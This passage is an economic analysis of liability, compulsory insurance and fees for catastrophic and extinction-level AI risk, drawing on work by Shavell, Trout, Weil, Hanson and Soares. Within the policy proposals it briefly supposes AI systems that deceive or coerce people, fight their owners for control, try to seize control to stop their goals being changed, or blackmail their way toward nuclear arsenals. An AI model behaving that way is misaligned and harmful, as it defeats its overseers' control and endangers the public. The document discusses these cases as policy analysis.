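A government could instead require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. This wouldn't make any developer more careful, at least if developers' wealth is fixed, but it would keep out the poorest ones, who have the least reason to take care. It would also keep out some poor firms whose work does more good than harm.

In Shavell's model, if insurers can see how careful their clients are, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement, because it also improves the behaviour of the firms that stay. If insurers can't see this, either policy can be better.

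His example, restated in millions of dollars, shows how insurance can do worse than an asset requirement. An accident does $100 million of harm. A precaution costing $2.49 million cuts its chance from 15% to 10%, which reduces expected harm by $5 million. Half the firms have $50 million in assets, so the precaution saves them $2.5 million in expected liability, just enough to make them take it. The other half have $20 million and would save only $1 million, so they don't take it. Requiring every firm to hold $50 million would exclude the firms that skip the precaution without affecting the rest.

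If the government replaced the rule with compulsory insurance, it would have to demand about $87 million in assets and cover combined to price out all the poorer firms. The richer firms would then need insurance too, and after paying the premium they would have roughly $46 million left to lose. The precaution would save them only about $2.3 million, so they would stop taking it.

The ranking may change when care affects how bad an accident is rather than how likely it is. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework Shavell's model for that case and find that it can be best to ban the activity for people who couldn't pay for the harm. Some of the most useful things an AI developer could do about a catastrophe, such as shutting down a system quickly, would make it less severe.

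Neither policy would work well for the $500 billion accident. A $50 billion asset requirement would let our developer operate as before, and a requirement near $500 billion would exclude all but a few of the world's largest companies.

### What owners can lose besides assets

In the simple model, owners with $50 billion at stake care a tenth as much about safety as they should. Economists have found two reasons the shortfall may be smaller, and one could matter a great deal for AI.

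Beard noticed in a 1990 article that limited assets can make care cheaper for a firm's owners. Suppose a developer spends $400 million on a safety measure that still leaves a 1% chance of an accident that year. If the accident happened, the victims would have taken the $400 million anyway, so the measure costs the owners $396 million on average. In theory, a firm with few assets might even take too much care for this reason. But as Shavell notes, the effect shrinks as the accident becomes less likely, so it hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

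More importantly, a bankrupt company's owners also lose the profits it would have made later. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms care about survival as well as their current assets. Suppose our developer's future profits are worth $450 billion today, on top of the $50 billion that courts could collect. An accident that destroyed the company would then cost its owners $500 billion. The measure would be worth $5 billion a year to them, the same as it is worth to the public.

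So a developer can be unable to pay for a catastrophe and still have strong financial reasons to prevent one. Most of an AI start-up's value lies in profits it hasn't earned yet, and the prospect of losing them could greatly strengthen its incentive to take care. It could even make the developer too careful. The same owners would pay $5 billion a year to halve the risk of a $60 billion accident, because that accident would also bankrupt them, but halving the risk is worth only $600 million a year to everyone else.

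An insurer that could see how much care the developer took would remove this excess. If the insurer paid the first $20 billion of the $60 billion loss, the developer would pay the other $40 billion and survive. The measure would then save the developer $400 million in expected losses and $200 million in premiums, a total equal to the measure's value to the public. If the insurer couldn't see the developer's care, it wouldn't lower the premium for taking the measure, and the developer would save only the $400 million.

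Evans and Gilpatric also show that fear of failing can make a firm less careful. If low earnings are the main threat to its survival, it takes even less care than the simple model predicts. But if accidents are the main threat, it takes more care than the model predicts, sometimes more than a firm that could pay for all the damage.

Suppose the longer tests still cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point, but slow our developer down and raise its yearly chance of commercial failure by 1.5 points. Owners who would lose $500 billion in either an accident or a commercial failure would turn the tests down even if they were free.

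Trout argues that for many AI start-ups, falling behind rivals is a more pressing danger than a loss that would bankrupt them. Nobody has measured the two risks for any real developer, and which is greater may differ between a young company that depends on its next funding round and a profitable one with years of cash. The desire to survive therefore doesn't show that start-ups are careful enough, or that they aren't, but it does mean we can't infer that a company is careless just because it could cause more damage than it could pay for.

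Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help firms in financial trouble, and they prefer minimum asset requirements. Trout raises three objections. The first is that making a firm lock up more money doesn't make it richer and may push it closer to closure. This seems right to the extent that the firm can't raise new money to meet the requirement. The second is that insurance doesn't simply postpone the cost of accidents, as Evans and Gilpatric suggest it does, because premiums bring part of that cost forward. A large premium does make the danger visible every year, but it also drains cash from a company that may already be short of it. The third is that insurers can set conditions and refuse cover as well as adjust prices.

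### Evidence from oil drillers and polluters

Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on polluters, whose victims are usually strangers too. Trout finds strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in this literature. He cites a 1990 article by Ringleb and Wiggins on large hazards that take years to cause harm, and on firms that shed hazardous work to avoid liability. A big company can leave dangerous work to a small one with few assets. An AI developer could try something similar by placing its riskiest experiments in a thinly funded subsidiary.

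The closest test of compulsory insurance is a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used Texas administrative data to compare how small and large drillers responded to the law. If small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to escape the cost of accidents, the law should have changed their behaviour most.

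Small firms' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less oil and gas. Larger firms with better records made up most of the lost production. Some expensive drilling stopped, and Boomhower thinks that drilling's costs to society may have exceeded its benefits.

This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can work where firms can't pay for their accidents. It is weaker evidence that insurers make any particular firm more careful, because part of the improvement probably came from production shifting to firms that were already safer. Texas insurers could also look up a driller's safety record, but no AI developer has a record of catastrophes from which an insurer could learn much. Oil spills are also usually far smaller than the losses at issue here.

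Firms also seem to become less careful when money runs short, even before they go bankrupt. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that American firms had more spills in years when their cash flow was low, and in the years just after. Spills were not related to future cash flow. In two natural experiments, where outside events changed some firms' finances but not others', spills rose among firms that lost money and fell among firms that gained it, compared with similar firms.

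That pattern could mean that poor firms stop worrying about damages they won't have to pay. It could also mean that they can't afford maintenance, in which case an insurance premium might make things worse.

Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 American firms that held water pollution permits and later went bankrupt. The firms' rate of releasing pollutants above permitted limits rose by 50% as they approached bankruptcy, and their compliance returned to its earlier level after they filed. Evans and Gilpatric would expect the rise in firms whose main worry is running out of money. The recovery doesn't fit the simplest version of the judgment-proof problem, since a firm that has just filed for bankruptcy has even less to lose. Relief from creditors or court supervision may explain it.

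Lenders, like insurers, can press a firm to reduce risk if they stand to lose money after an accident and have some control over the firm. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, studied a 2008 court ruling against Apex Oil that made it harder for companies to shed the cost of certain pollutants in bankruptcy. The ruling meant that lenders to such companies stood to lose more after a pollution claim. Bond prices fell, interest rates on loans rose relative to benchmark rates, and lenders to firms near bankruptcy gained a financial reason to press for lower emissions.

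### How much insurers can offer

Trout derives his $20 billion ceiling on commercial cover from the largest policies he could find. Airlines and nuclear operators hold single policies that pay out in the low billions of dollars, and some companies hold several.

The $20 billion is the most coverage that any company has bought. A developer that offered to pay enough might find more, but it wouldn't find anything close to $450 billion. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, meaning what they own minus what they owe, at about $1.1 trillion. If insurers set aside money for the whole $450 billion, covering a single developer would tie up about two-fifths of the capital that backs insurance on the country's homes, cars and businesses.

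In its 2026 registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it may face large uninsured losses. According to the National Law Review, which quotes the filing, Anthropic said there may be no single insurer with enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident, and that the whole industry together may not have enough either. Companies have good legal reasons to mention every conceivable problem in these filings, so the warning doesn't measure how much insurers could cover.

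### Which developers could pay

Trout believes Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion claim because each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars in July 2025.

The start-ups, by contrast, had annualized revenues ranging from less than $10 million at Imbue to about $2 billion at Anthropic. Much of what they owned was software, brand names and the knowledge of their staff, which victims can't easily turn into compensation. California law also voids clauses that stop employees from joining competitors, so a company's best engineers could leave soon after an accident. Trout thought Anthropic was the most likely of them to survive a $20 billion liability, because it might have raised more money in time.

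OpenAI was harder to judge. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but it lost $5 billion in 2024, according to one report. It probably didn't have $20 billion in cash, so its ability to pay depended on whether investors would give it more money just after a disaster. They might have done so, or they might have sold whatever they could and pushed it into bankruptcy. xAI had a richer backer in Elon Musk, whose fortune Trout put at about $374 billion. But because of limited liability, victims could count on that fortune only if Musk chose to help or a court made him.

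These figures go out of date quickly. By 2026 Anthropic was preparing a share sale that the National Law Review described as potentially record-breaking. A successful sale could raise enough cash for the company to survive a $20 billion claim, at least until it spent the money. A high valuation alone wouldn't be enough, because it mostly reflects the future profits investors hope for, which an accident might destroy.

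A company also has some control over how much victims could collect. Shavell points out that firms can raise capital but can also shield assets from liability. A developer that rents its chips has less to lose than one that owns them. Trout couldn't tell whether xAI owned or rented the 200,000 chips in its Colossus supercomputer, which he valued at roughly $4 billion. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so victims of a DeepMind accident would want a court to hold Alphabet liable too. If self-insurance is supposed to make developers careful, who owns the assets matters as much as the size of the company.

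### Rich developers and small ones

The effect of compulsory insurance depends on how much the firm already has to lose. The table below compares three developers that run the same risk of the $500 billion accident. It uses the simple model in which owners lose only current assets. Each developer must carry $20 billion of cover from an insurer that can observe how careful the developer is. In every case, the safety measure is worth $5 billion a year to the public.

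| Assets that courts could collect | Most the developer would pay for the measure without cover | Most it would pay with $20 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|
| **$1 billion** | $10 million | About $210 million |
| **$50 billion** | $500 million | About $700 million |
| **$400 billion** | $4 billion | About $4.2 billion |

Insurance adds about $200 million a year to each developer's incentive, because that is the discount on the premium. This raises the smallest developer's incentive about twentyfold but the richest one's by only 5%. Trout therefore expects insurers to help with small AI firms that couldn't pay for an accident, but to change little for companies with enormous assets.

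Compulsory cover works best for a small developer when the catastrophe is smaller. In the $20 billion accident, a company with $1 billion would pay at most $10 million a year for the measure if it insured itself. With full cover from an insurer that could observe how careful it was, it would pay up to $200 million a year, which is what the measure is worth to the public. The two richer developers would pay that much even if they insured themselves, because they have enough assets to pay for the whole loss.

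The small developer would still have to pay the premium. At the odds we have assumed, that would be $200 million a year even after it adopted the measure, or a fifth of its assets. Shavell argues that a worthwhile business could borrow against its future earnings to pay this. If investors refused to lend, the developer would have to stop the risky activity, and richer developers might take over its customers, much as larger drillers took over production in Texas. Those developers would have more of their own money at stake, but a $20 billion policy would give them little extra reason to be careful.

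## Whether developers already bear the risk of extinction

The third accident in our example kills everybody, including the developer's owners and staff. They already have their lives at stake, which ought to worry them more than any premium. An insurer would also never have to pay a claim, so insurance may seem to add nothing here.

### Where the argument holds

The argument is right about insurers. Their expected claims from extinction are zero however likely it is, so an insurer that charged for the risk would lose business to one that didn't. Capital rules don't give insurers a reason to price extinction either, because insurers hold that capital to pay claims.

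An insurer's financial losses reach their limit well before extinction, because its shareholders can lose only the capital they put in. Once a disaster has bankrupted the insurer, another billion deaths cost them nothing extra. The same is true of the developer's shareholders.

Extinction would kill the insurer's owners and staff as well as the developer's. If fear of death makes a developer careful, it should also make an insurer careful, and the insurer gains little from the dangerous system beyond its premium. But only the developer can stop a training run. The insurer can refuse to cover it, which matters only if the developer needs the cover.

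So the argument depends on whether the developer's own stake is large enough to make it careful.

### How small the private share is

If the developer employs 5,000 people and each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American policymakers use, the employees' lives come to $50 billion. Adding the developer's $50 billion in assets gives a private loss of $100 billion. Eight billion lives at the same value come to $80 quadrillion, so the developer and its employees bear about one part in 800,000 of the loss.

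Even that share is an overestimate, because dead owners have no use for their assets. If we count only lives, the share falls to one part in 1.6 million. Employees also care about their families and friends, which raises the share, but even if each employee cared about 100 other people as much as about themselves, it would be only about one part in 16,000.

The table shows the value of removing different amounts of extinction risk. The bottom row is our safety measure, which cuts the yearly chance from 2% to 1%.

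| Yearly chance of extinction removed | Worth to the developer's owners and staff | Worth to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **One in a million** | $100,000 | $80 billion |
| **One in 10,000** | $10 million | $8 trillion |
| **One in 100** | $1 billion | $800 trillion |

The last figure, $80 quadrillion, is about 700 times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. Values like this come from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. It doesn't follow that any of them could pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and most of the world is much poorer than the Americans the estimate is based on. Money also couldn't compensate anyone after extinction, and the total leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The figure is better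 read as a sign of how wide the gap is than as a price.

Economists can justify more safety spending without such enormous sums. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk, or about $300 billion for the United States, is justified even if future generations count for nothing. By comparison, our developer's owners and staff would pay $1 billion a year to remove a 1% risk.

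Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. The developer's owners needn't be unusually selfish to spend too little, because almost all of the benefit of prevention would go to other people.

### Whether fear of death is enough

People don't treat their own death as a $10 million expense, though. A founder who believed that a training run had a one-in-three chance of killing him might refuse to start it at any price, even if he ignored the risk to everyone else. His fear only has to outweigh what he expects to gain from the run, even if it falls far short of the harm to the world.

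This is a good reply when the risk is large and the people in charge believe it is. The 2023 Bayesian Investor blog post *foom liability* ("foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively) makes a similar point. The blogger isn't much worried that Google DeepMind would train a system it thought had a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The reply is much weaker for small risks. People accept roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death to make a long car journey, and a developer's staff would presumably accept the same for an interesting job. Yet on the figures above, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $80 billion to the world's population as a whole.

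Weil grants on AXRP that destroying the world would be bad for the developer but thinks it would be orders of magnitude worse for everyone else. He imagines a system with a 50% chance of earning its maker $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion, while on our figures its owners and staff face an expected loss of $100,000, so they go ahead. The expected loss to the world is $80 billion, so the system does more harm than good unless customers gain at least another $30 billion from it.

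Competition can lead even founders who strongly fear death to race rather than slow down. Suppose a founder thinks that whoever builds the first very powerful system will decide whether humanity survives. He puts the chance of extinction at 5% if he builds it, and at 10% if he stops and a rival he considers reckless builds it instead. He can tell himself that racing makes him safer. If every founder thinks this way about the others, their fear will lead them all to race.

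How much developers fear extinction also depends on how likely they think it is. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Weil whether the real problem might be that developers misjudge the danger, and Weil agreed that this was a fair criticism of relying on liability alone. He gave the example of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who doesn't really believe in extinction risk. If a leader puts the risk at one in a billion when it is really one in a thousand, the prospect of his own death deters him a million times less than it should.

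Weil answers that compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious decision-maker. But the insurer would correct the leader's estimate only for the smaller accidents it would have to pay for, because it has no financial reason to correct his estimate of the risk of extinction. Whether this also reduces the risk of extinction depends on how closely the two kinds of accident are connected.

### Gambles that some people would accept

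Someone can believe in the danger, fear death and still go ahead because the potential gain is so large. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should accept some risk of extinction in return for faster growth. In his simplest model (presented at Markus' Academy, 2023), a planner decides on everyone's behalf, and AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones finds that people might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a roughly fifty-fold rise in income.

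The arithmetic is short. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and each doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.7. After T years of AI-driven growth, wellbeing is 6 + 0.1T, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T). The planner chooses the T that makes this product as large as possible:

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The product of wellbeing and the chance of being alive peaks at 40 years. By then wellbeing has risen from 6 to 10, but the chance of being alive is only 67%. The product is therefore 6.7, which is more than the 6 people would have had without AI.

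The result depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich. Suppose instead that each doubling of income adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, starting with 0.5. Wellbeing can then never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would not justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With the same growth and the same yearly risk, the planner would stop after four or five years, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

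A developer's leaders might therefore accept a gamble that most people would refuse, because they value great wealth more. An ageing founder who hopes that AI will cure ageing has fewer years to lose and more to gain, so he could accept the gamble without being ignorant or reckless. But he would also be taking it for eight billion other people, and no court or market requires him to get their consent.

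Jones's planner also has few options. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a commentary on his paper, adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of growing without advanced AI, which weaken the case for accepting a high risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a well-meaning planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk from an AI takeover, even if the risk were low. So even someone willing to accept the risk should want to spend heavily on reducing it, and a developer's private stake justifies hardly any of that spending.

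### Paying people in advance

Since nobody can collect damages after extinction, any charge for the risk has to come earlier. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, describes such a charge, which he calls apocalypse insurance. A developer that wanted to risk people's lives would have to pay them in advance for permission. Soares compares this to aircraft, which expose the people below to a very small risk of a crash. If the risk is small enough and the payment large enough, both sides can benefit.

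If a life is valued at $10 million, a developer that imposed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would owe everyone alive $10, or $80 billion in total. For a 1% risk, it would owe each person $100,000. Our developer, with $50 billion, could pay in full only for risks below about one in 1.6 million.

The main objection is that this amounts to a ban. It would rule out a project with a small chance of killing everyone even if success would make almost everyone far better off. Soares would let developers borrow against their future success, but a developer could then promise humanity a share of an enormous future fortune, pay nothing now and carry on as before.

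Somebody would also have to set the price. Soares suggests prediction markets, where people bet on future events. But an ordinary bet on extinction has the same flaw as an insurance policy, because the winners could not collect. If every person has to consent, anyone who would not accept any amount of money can block the project.

Soares admits he hasn't worked out the details. He doesn't expect the world to adopt the idea and argues instead for an international shutdown of AI development. He claims that risking other people's lives without being able to pay for them is a kind of theft, so even people who distrust government should object to it. Defenders of self-insurance have no obvious answer to this argument, but a regulator couldn't practically use it to decide what to charge.

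### Damages that rise with the warning signs

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would instead charge developers after smaller accidents. His post *foom liability* prompted the one on Bayesian Investor. Hanson is less worried about extinction than many people in this debate, and he wanted a rule that would do a lot of good if the danger is real and little harm if it isn't. He assumes that for every AI that could kill everyone, many more would fail partway, perhaps by getting caught trying to hide their plans. If developers had to pay heavily for those failures, they would also steer away from the worst case.

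Under his rule, a developer would be strictly liable and would owe:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a number greater than 1. N counts how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
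- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property that didn't belong to its owners.

If M is $10 million, H is $90 million and F is 3, the developer owes $100 million when none of the conditions are present, $900 million when two are, $8.1 billion when four are, and about $73 billion when six are. The last amount is more than our developer has, so Hanson would require developers to carry liability insurance.

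Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it gives every condition equal weight and many of the conditions are matters of degree. An AI can be partly self-improving, for example. Hanson told him the formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil thinks they would still need a lot. The formula does have a political advantage, because people who disagree about the danger could accept its form and argue only about M and F. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said he could see the rule helping if countries enforced it worldwide.

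It would also miss some alarming events. The Bayesian Investor post describes an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, but somebody shuts it down before it has clearly harmed any innocent person. The blogger suggests a penalty of about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Hanson has said that the damages he proposes apply only where the AI hurt somebody, so this developer might owe nothing.

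### Punitive damages for near misses

American courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would use them to make a developer pay for harm it risked but didn't cause. His example is an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill and can sue. The accident also shows that the developer released a system it didn't fully control, which might have done something far worse.

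Each victim's share of the punitive damages would be:

S = U × (C₁ / C) × (E₁ / E)

U is the expected harm from disasters too large for any court to collect on, given what a reasonable developer would have known beforehand. C₁ is the victim's own loss, and C is all the harm the developer should have expected to pay compensation for. E₁ measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uncollectable risk. If halving the chance of the injury also halves that risk, E₁ is 1, and if it cuts the risk by only 10%, E₁ is 0.2. E is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

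Weil mentions a system that might kill a million people, with odds of one in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with odds of one in a million. At $10 million a life, U is $1 billion for the first risk plus $80 billion for the second, or $81 billion. Suppose the system also had a one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion accident like the drug trial, so that C is $100 million. The developer would pay punitive damages only if that accident happened, so they would have to be $810 billion to average $81 billion.

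The $810 billion charge is meant to solve the problem of uncollectable harm, but our developer can't pay it. With its own $50 billion and a $20 billion insurance policy, it would pay at most $70 billion, or $7 billion on average, less than a tenth of what Weil intends. Requiring insurance might not add even the $20 billion, because some American states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages.

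In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) makes four other objections. The proposal has no precedent and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find. Courts would be inconsistent in estimating the link between those accidents and larger risks. And developers might decide that good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety measures.

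Weil concedes much of the legal point. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and he doesn't expect courts to drop that condition, so he looks mainly to legislation. He is less troubled by inconsistent juries, because a developer responds to the damages it expects on average. But this argument holds only if the developer can pay. Bankruptcy limits what it pays when awards are too high, so those awards no longer fully offset the ones that are too low, and large errors in both directions still weaken the incentive.

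### A fee on every training run

Trout instead proposes a compulsory government fee for each large training run. Developers would pay it whether or not anything went wrong, so it wouldn't depend on a warning accident. He leaves out private insurers so that the government can act on developers directly.

A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn a bonus. For example, if the group expected 10% of experts to put a risk at one in 1,000 and 20% did, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly as long as they expect most others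 to do the same.

Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using its own answers. Developers could agree to lie and keep all their fees low, but each would gain by reporting its rivals' risks, because that would raise its rivals' costs.

The money would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add more when many of them backed the same one. Under the formula Trout borrows, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would have $25 million in total, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get no public money.

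The main objection is that the survey rewards honest answers, which can still be wrong, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against. Trout replies that the survey would draw on more private knowledge than a court or agency could, and that developers could reveal how dangerous a model is without exposing its secrets. He is probably right, but he accepts that the method needs more testing.

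The fee could also repeat a mistake that Trout finds in nuclear power, where the government charged plants according to their maximum output, which gave operators no reason to run them more safely. He recommends linking his fee to the computing power behind a model. Unless the fee also reflects each developer's precautions, it will discourage large models without making any of them safer.

Trout notes that a government couldn't pay for extinction either. It would have no budgetary reason to set the fee correctly, so it would do so only if voters or officials cared. It also couldn't charge the full price of $80 billion for a one-in-a-million risk. But even a thousandth of that, $80 million, is 800 times what the same risk is worth to our developer's owners and staff.

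### Whether insuring smaller disasters helps

An insurer prices only the accidents it might pay for, so it reduces the risk of extinction only if the precautions it rewards also help prevent extinction.

Suppose our developer runs a 2% yearly risk of the $20 billion accident, and the same fault carries a one-in-50,000 chance of extinction. Longer tests costing $150 million a year would halve both risks. An insurer that can see the tests would cut the premium by $200 million, so the developer would run them. The chance of extinction would then fall to one in 100,000, even though nobody charged the developer for that risk.

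The developer could also buy a monitoring tool for $20 million a year. Like the longer tests, the tool would halve the chance of the $20 billion accident, but only by catching clumsy failures that a more capable system wouldn't make. The insurer would give the same $200 million discount for it, even though it leaves the risk of extinction unchanged. The developer buys the tool and drops the longer tests, which would now save it only another $100 million.

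A self-insuring developer with $50 billion would make exactly the same choice. The trouble comes from putting a price on the smaller accident alone.

Weil, too, worries that developers might eliminate the accidents that lead to lawsuits without fixing what could cause a catastrophe. His formula includes a measure of linkage, E₁, to prevent this, but an ordinary insurance premium includes nothing like it. Fewer small accidents would also mean fewer chances to learn that something was wrong.

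The link breaks completely if the worst systems give no warning. Weil (2024) says in *The limits of liability* that liability can't deal with an uninsurable risk that is unlikely to produce smaller accidents first. Filan worries that a highly capable AI might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil thinks some dangerous systems would reveal themselves. One might want only to finish its drug trial and not mind being caught afterwards. Another might try to take control before it was strong enough because it feared that its makers were about to change its goals. He doesn't claim to know how common such failures would be.

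If developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a costly accident before it caused extinction, they have a reason to make it safer even if no accident has happened yet. But a leader who is sure that his systems are safe won't expect those accidents either, so he won't have that reason unless an insurer charges him for the risk.

The Bayesian Investor post argues that insurance is most valuable in that case. The blogger worries about an overconfident developer whose system he thinks has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The developer's insurer sees a 5% chance that the system will start a minor war. A premium for the war might stop the developer, even though nobody has priced the risk of extinction. The blogger would require the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, and he guesses that liability would provide about a tenth of the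 ideal incentive.

He isn't optimistic about the result, even if countries agreed on the rules. He sees a 10% chance of the outcome he hopes for, in which insurers first ask for more than $10 billion, come down to $3 billion over the next year and a half, and push developers to do more safety research in the meantime. He gives 55% to a ban that developers find ways around. He gives another 20% to the requirement having no real effect and developers carrying on at full speed, which he thinks could easily happen if the rules let them self-insure. He puts the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5%, which he still considers a great deal given the stakes. These figures are one person's guesses.

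## Why insurers find extreme losses hard to price

The fair premiums in the earlier examples left out the insurer's running costs and the return its investors expect. For a rare $20 billion loss, that return can be several times the expected claims.

### What goes into a premium

Leaving tax aside, a yearly premium has three parts:

premium = pL + E + rK

L is the policy limit and p is the yearly chance of a claim that uses all of it, so pL is the expected loss. E is expenses, such as brokers' commissions, inspections and claims handling. K is the capital the insurer holds against the policy. The insurer can keep that capital in safe bonds, but investors could lose all of it, so they want a higher return than the bonds pay, and r is the difference.

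Suppose the policy limit is $20 billion, the insurer holds capital equal to the whole limit, and investors want an extra 8% a year on that capital, a rate assumed here for illustration. The capital then costs $1.6 billion a year, however safe the developer is.

| Yearly chance of a full claim | Expected loss | Cost of capital | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01%** | $2 million | $1.6 billion | $1.602 billion |
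| **0.1%** | $20 million | $1.6 billion | $1.62 billion |
| **0.5%** | $100 million | $1.6 billion | $1.7 billion |
| **1%** | $200 million | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| **2%** | $400 million | $1.6 billion | $2 billion |

The risk in the bottom row is 200 times that in the top row, but the premium is only a quarter higher. A developer that halved its risk from 1% to 0.5% would cut its premium by less than 6%.

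Halving the risk saves $100 million a year in expected claims, and the premium still falls by the same amount. But other factors that affect the price can easily obscure a discount of that size. If investors wanted a return of 8.5% instead of 8%, the premium would rise by $100 million and cancel the discount.

The total price also affects whether anyone buys the policy. Trout reports that insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. Here, at a 1% risk, expected claims are 11% of the premium. A developer with $50 billion could keep the risk without raising new capital, since its cash and data centres already back its debts. Its owners would have to be very risk-averse to pay an extra $1.6 billion a year to insure it instead.

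Insurers told Trout that they might cover an AI developer's catastrophic risks for 6% to 10% of the policy limit, if the limit were at most a few hundred million dollars. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Much of the 6% to 10% may pay for capital and for the insurers' own uncertainty, so it doesn't mean that they expect a claim every 10 to 17 years. Trout expects that they wouldn't offer cover for limits much above $500 million.

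### How insurers can make capital cheaper

Backing the whole limit with separate capital is the most expensive way to sell the policy. An insurer that also covers Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes can use the same capital to back all three risks, because they are unlikely to happen in the same year. If the AI policy then needed only $2 billion of additional capital, that capital would cost $160 million a year. Halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% would then cut the developer's premium by 28%, from $360 million to $260 million.

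Reinsurance spreads the loss further. The insurer could keep $1 billion of the risk and pass $500 million to each of 38 reinsurers, each of which would combine its share with other risks from around the world. The reinsurers would charge for their own capital, so reinsurance saves money only to the extent that they are better diversified than the insurer. Where reinsurance isn't available, *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. But the buyers normally put up the full amount in advance, which brings the price back towards that of the fully backed policy in the table.

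An insurer could also hold too little capital. A rule that it must survive all but the worst year in 200, taken literally, would require no capital for a single policy with a 0.4% chance of a claim. The insurer could sell the policy cheaply, for $80 million plus expenses, and then fail to pay if an accident happened. It would then be as judgment-proof as the developer it insured.

### No history and a moving target

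An underwriter would normally estimate p, the yearly chance of an accident, from past claims. Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a $20 billion accident, for a total of 20 safe years. One would expect that record if the yearly chance were 0.01%, but there would still be a 5% probability of seeing it if the chance were 14%. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 safe years.

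An underwriter who thought 0.1% and 1.9% equally likely could start from the average of 1%, which gives an expected loss of $200 million. But she would have good reason to charge more, because if the truth is 1.9%, the insurer has probably undercharged all its AI clients, and selling more policies increases the loss instead of averaging it out. Trout finds that early premiums for new risks tend to be high for reasons like this. Insurers can often avoid this problem by selling small policies and waiting for claims, but with a new catastrophic risk the first claim could ruin them, so they tend to leave the market.

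Past claims would be of limited use if the product changed every few months. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, which means it grows eightfold over a one-year policy. Suppose the annual probability of a catastrophe started at 0.5% and grew at the same rate. It would reach 4% by the last day and average about 1.7% over the year. For a $20 billion loss, an insurer that set the price on the first day would charge for $100 million of expected losses, when the expected losses were really about $340 million.

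Nobody has shown that an AI system's danger grows in step with its ability, and better safeguards could reduce the danger. Trout and colleagues say that AI agents have become more accurate and better aligned with what users want, but that their reliability has improved more slowly than their abilities. An underwriter could sell three-month policies, reserve the right to change the price when the developer releases a new model, or charge from the start for a system that doesn't exist yet. The last option would overcharge a developer that planned no risky release.

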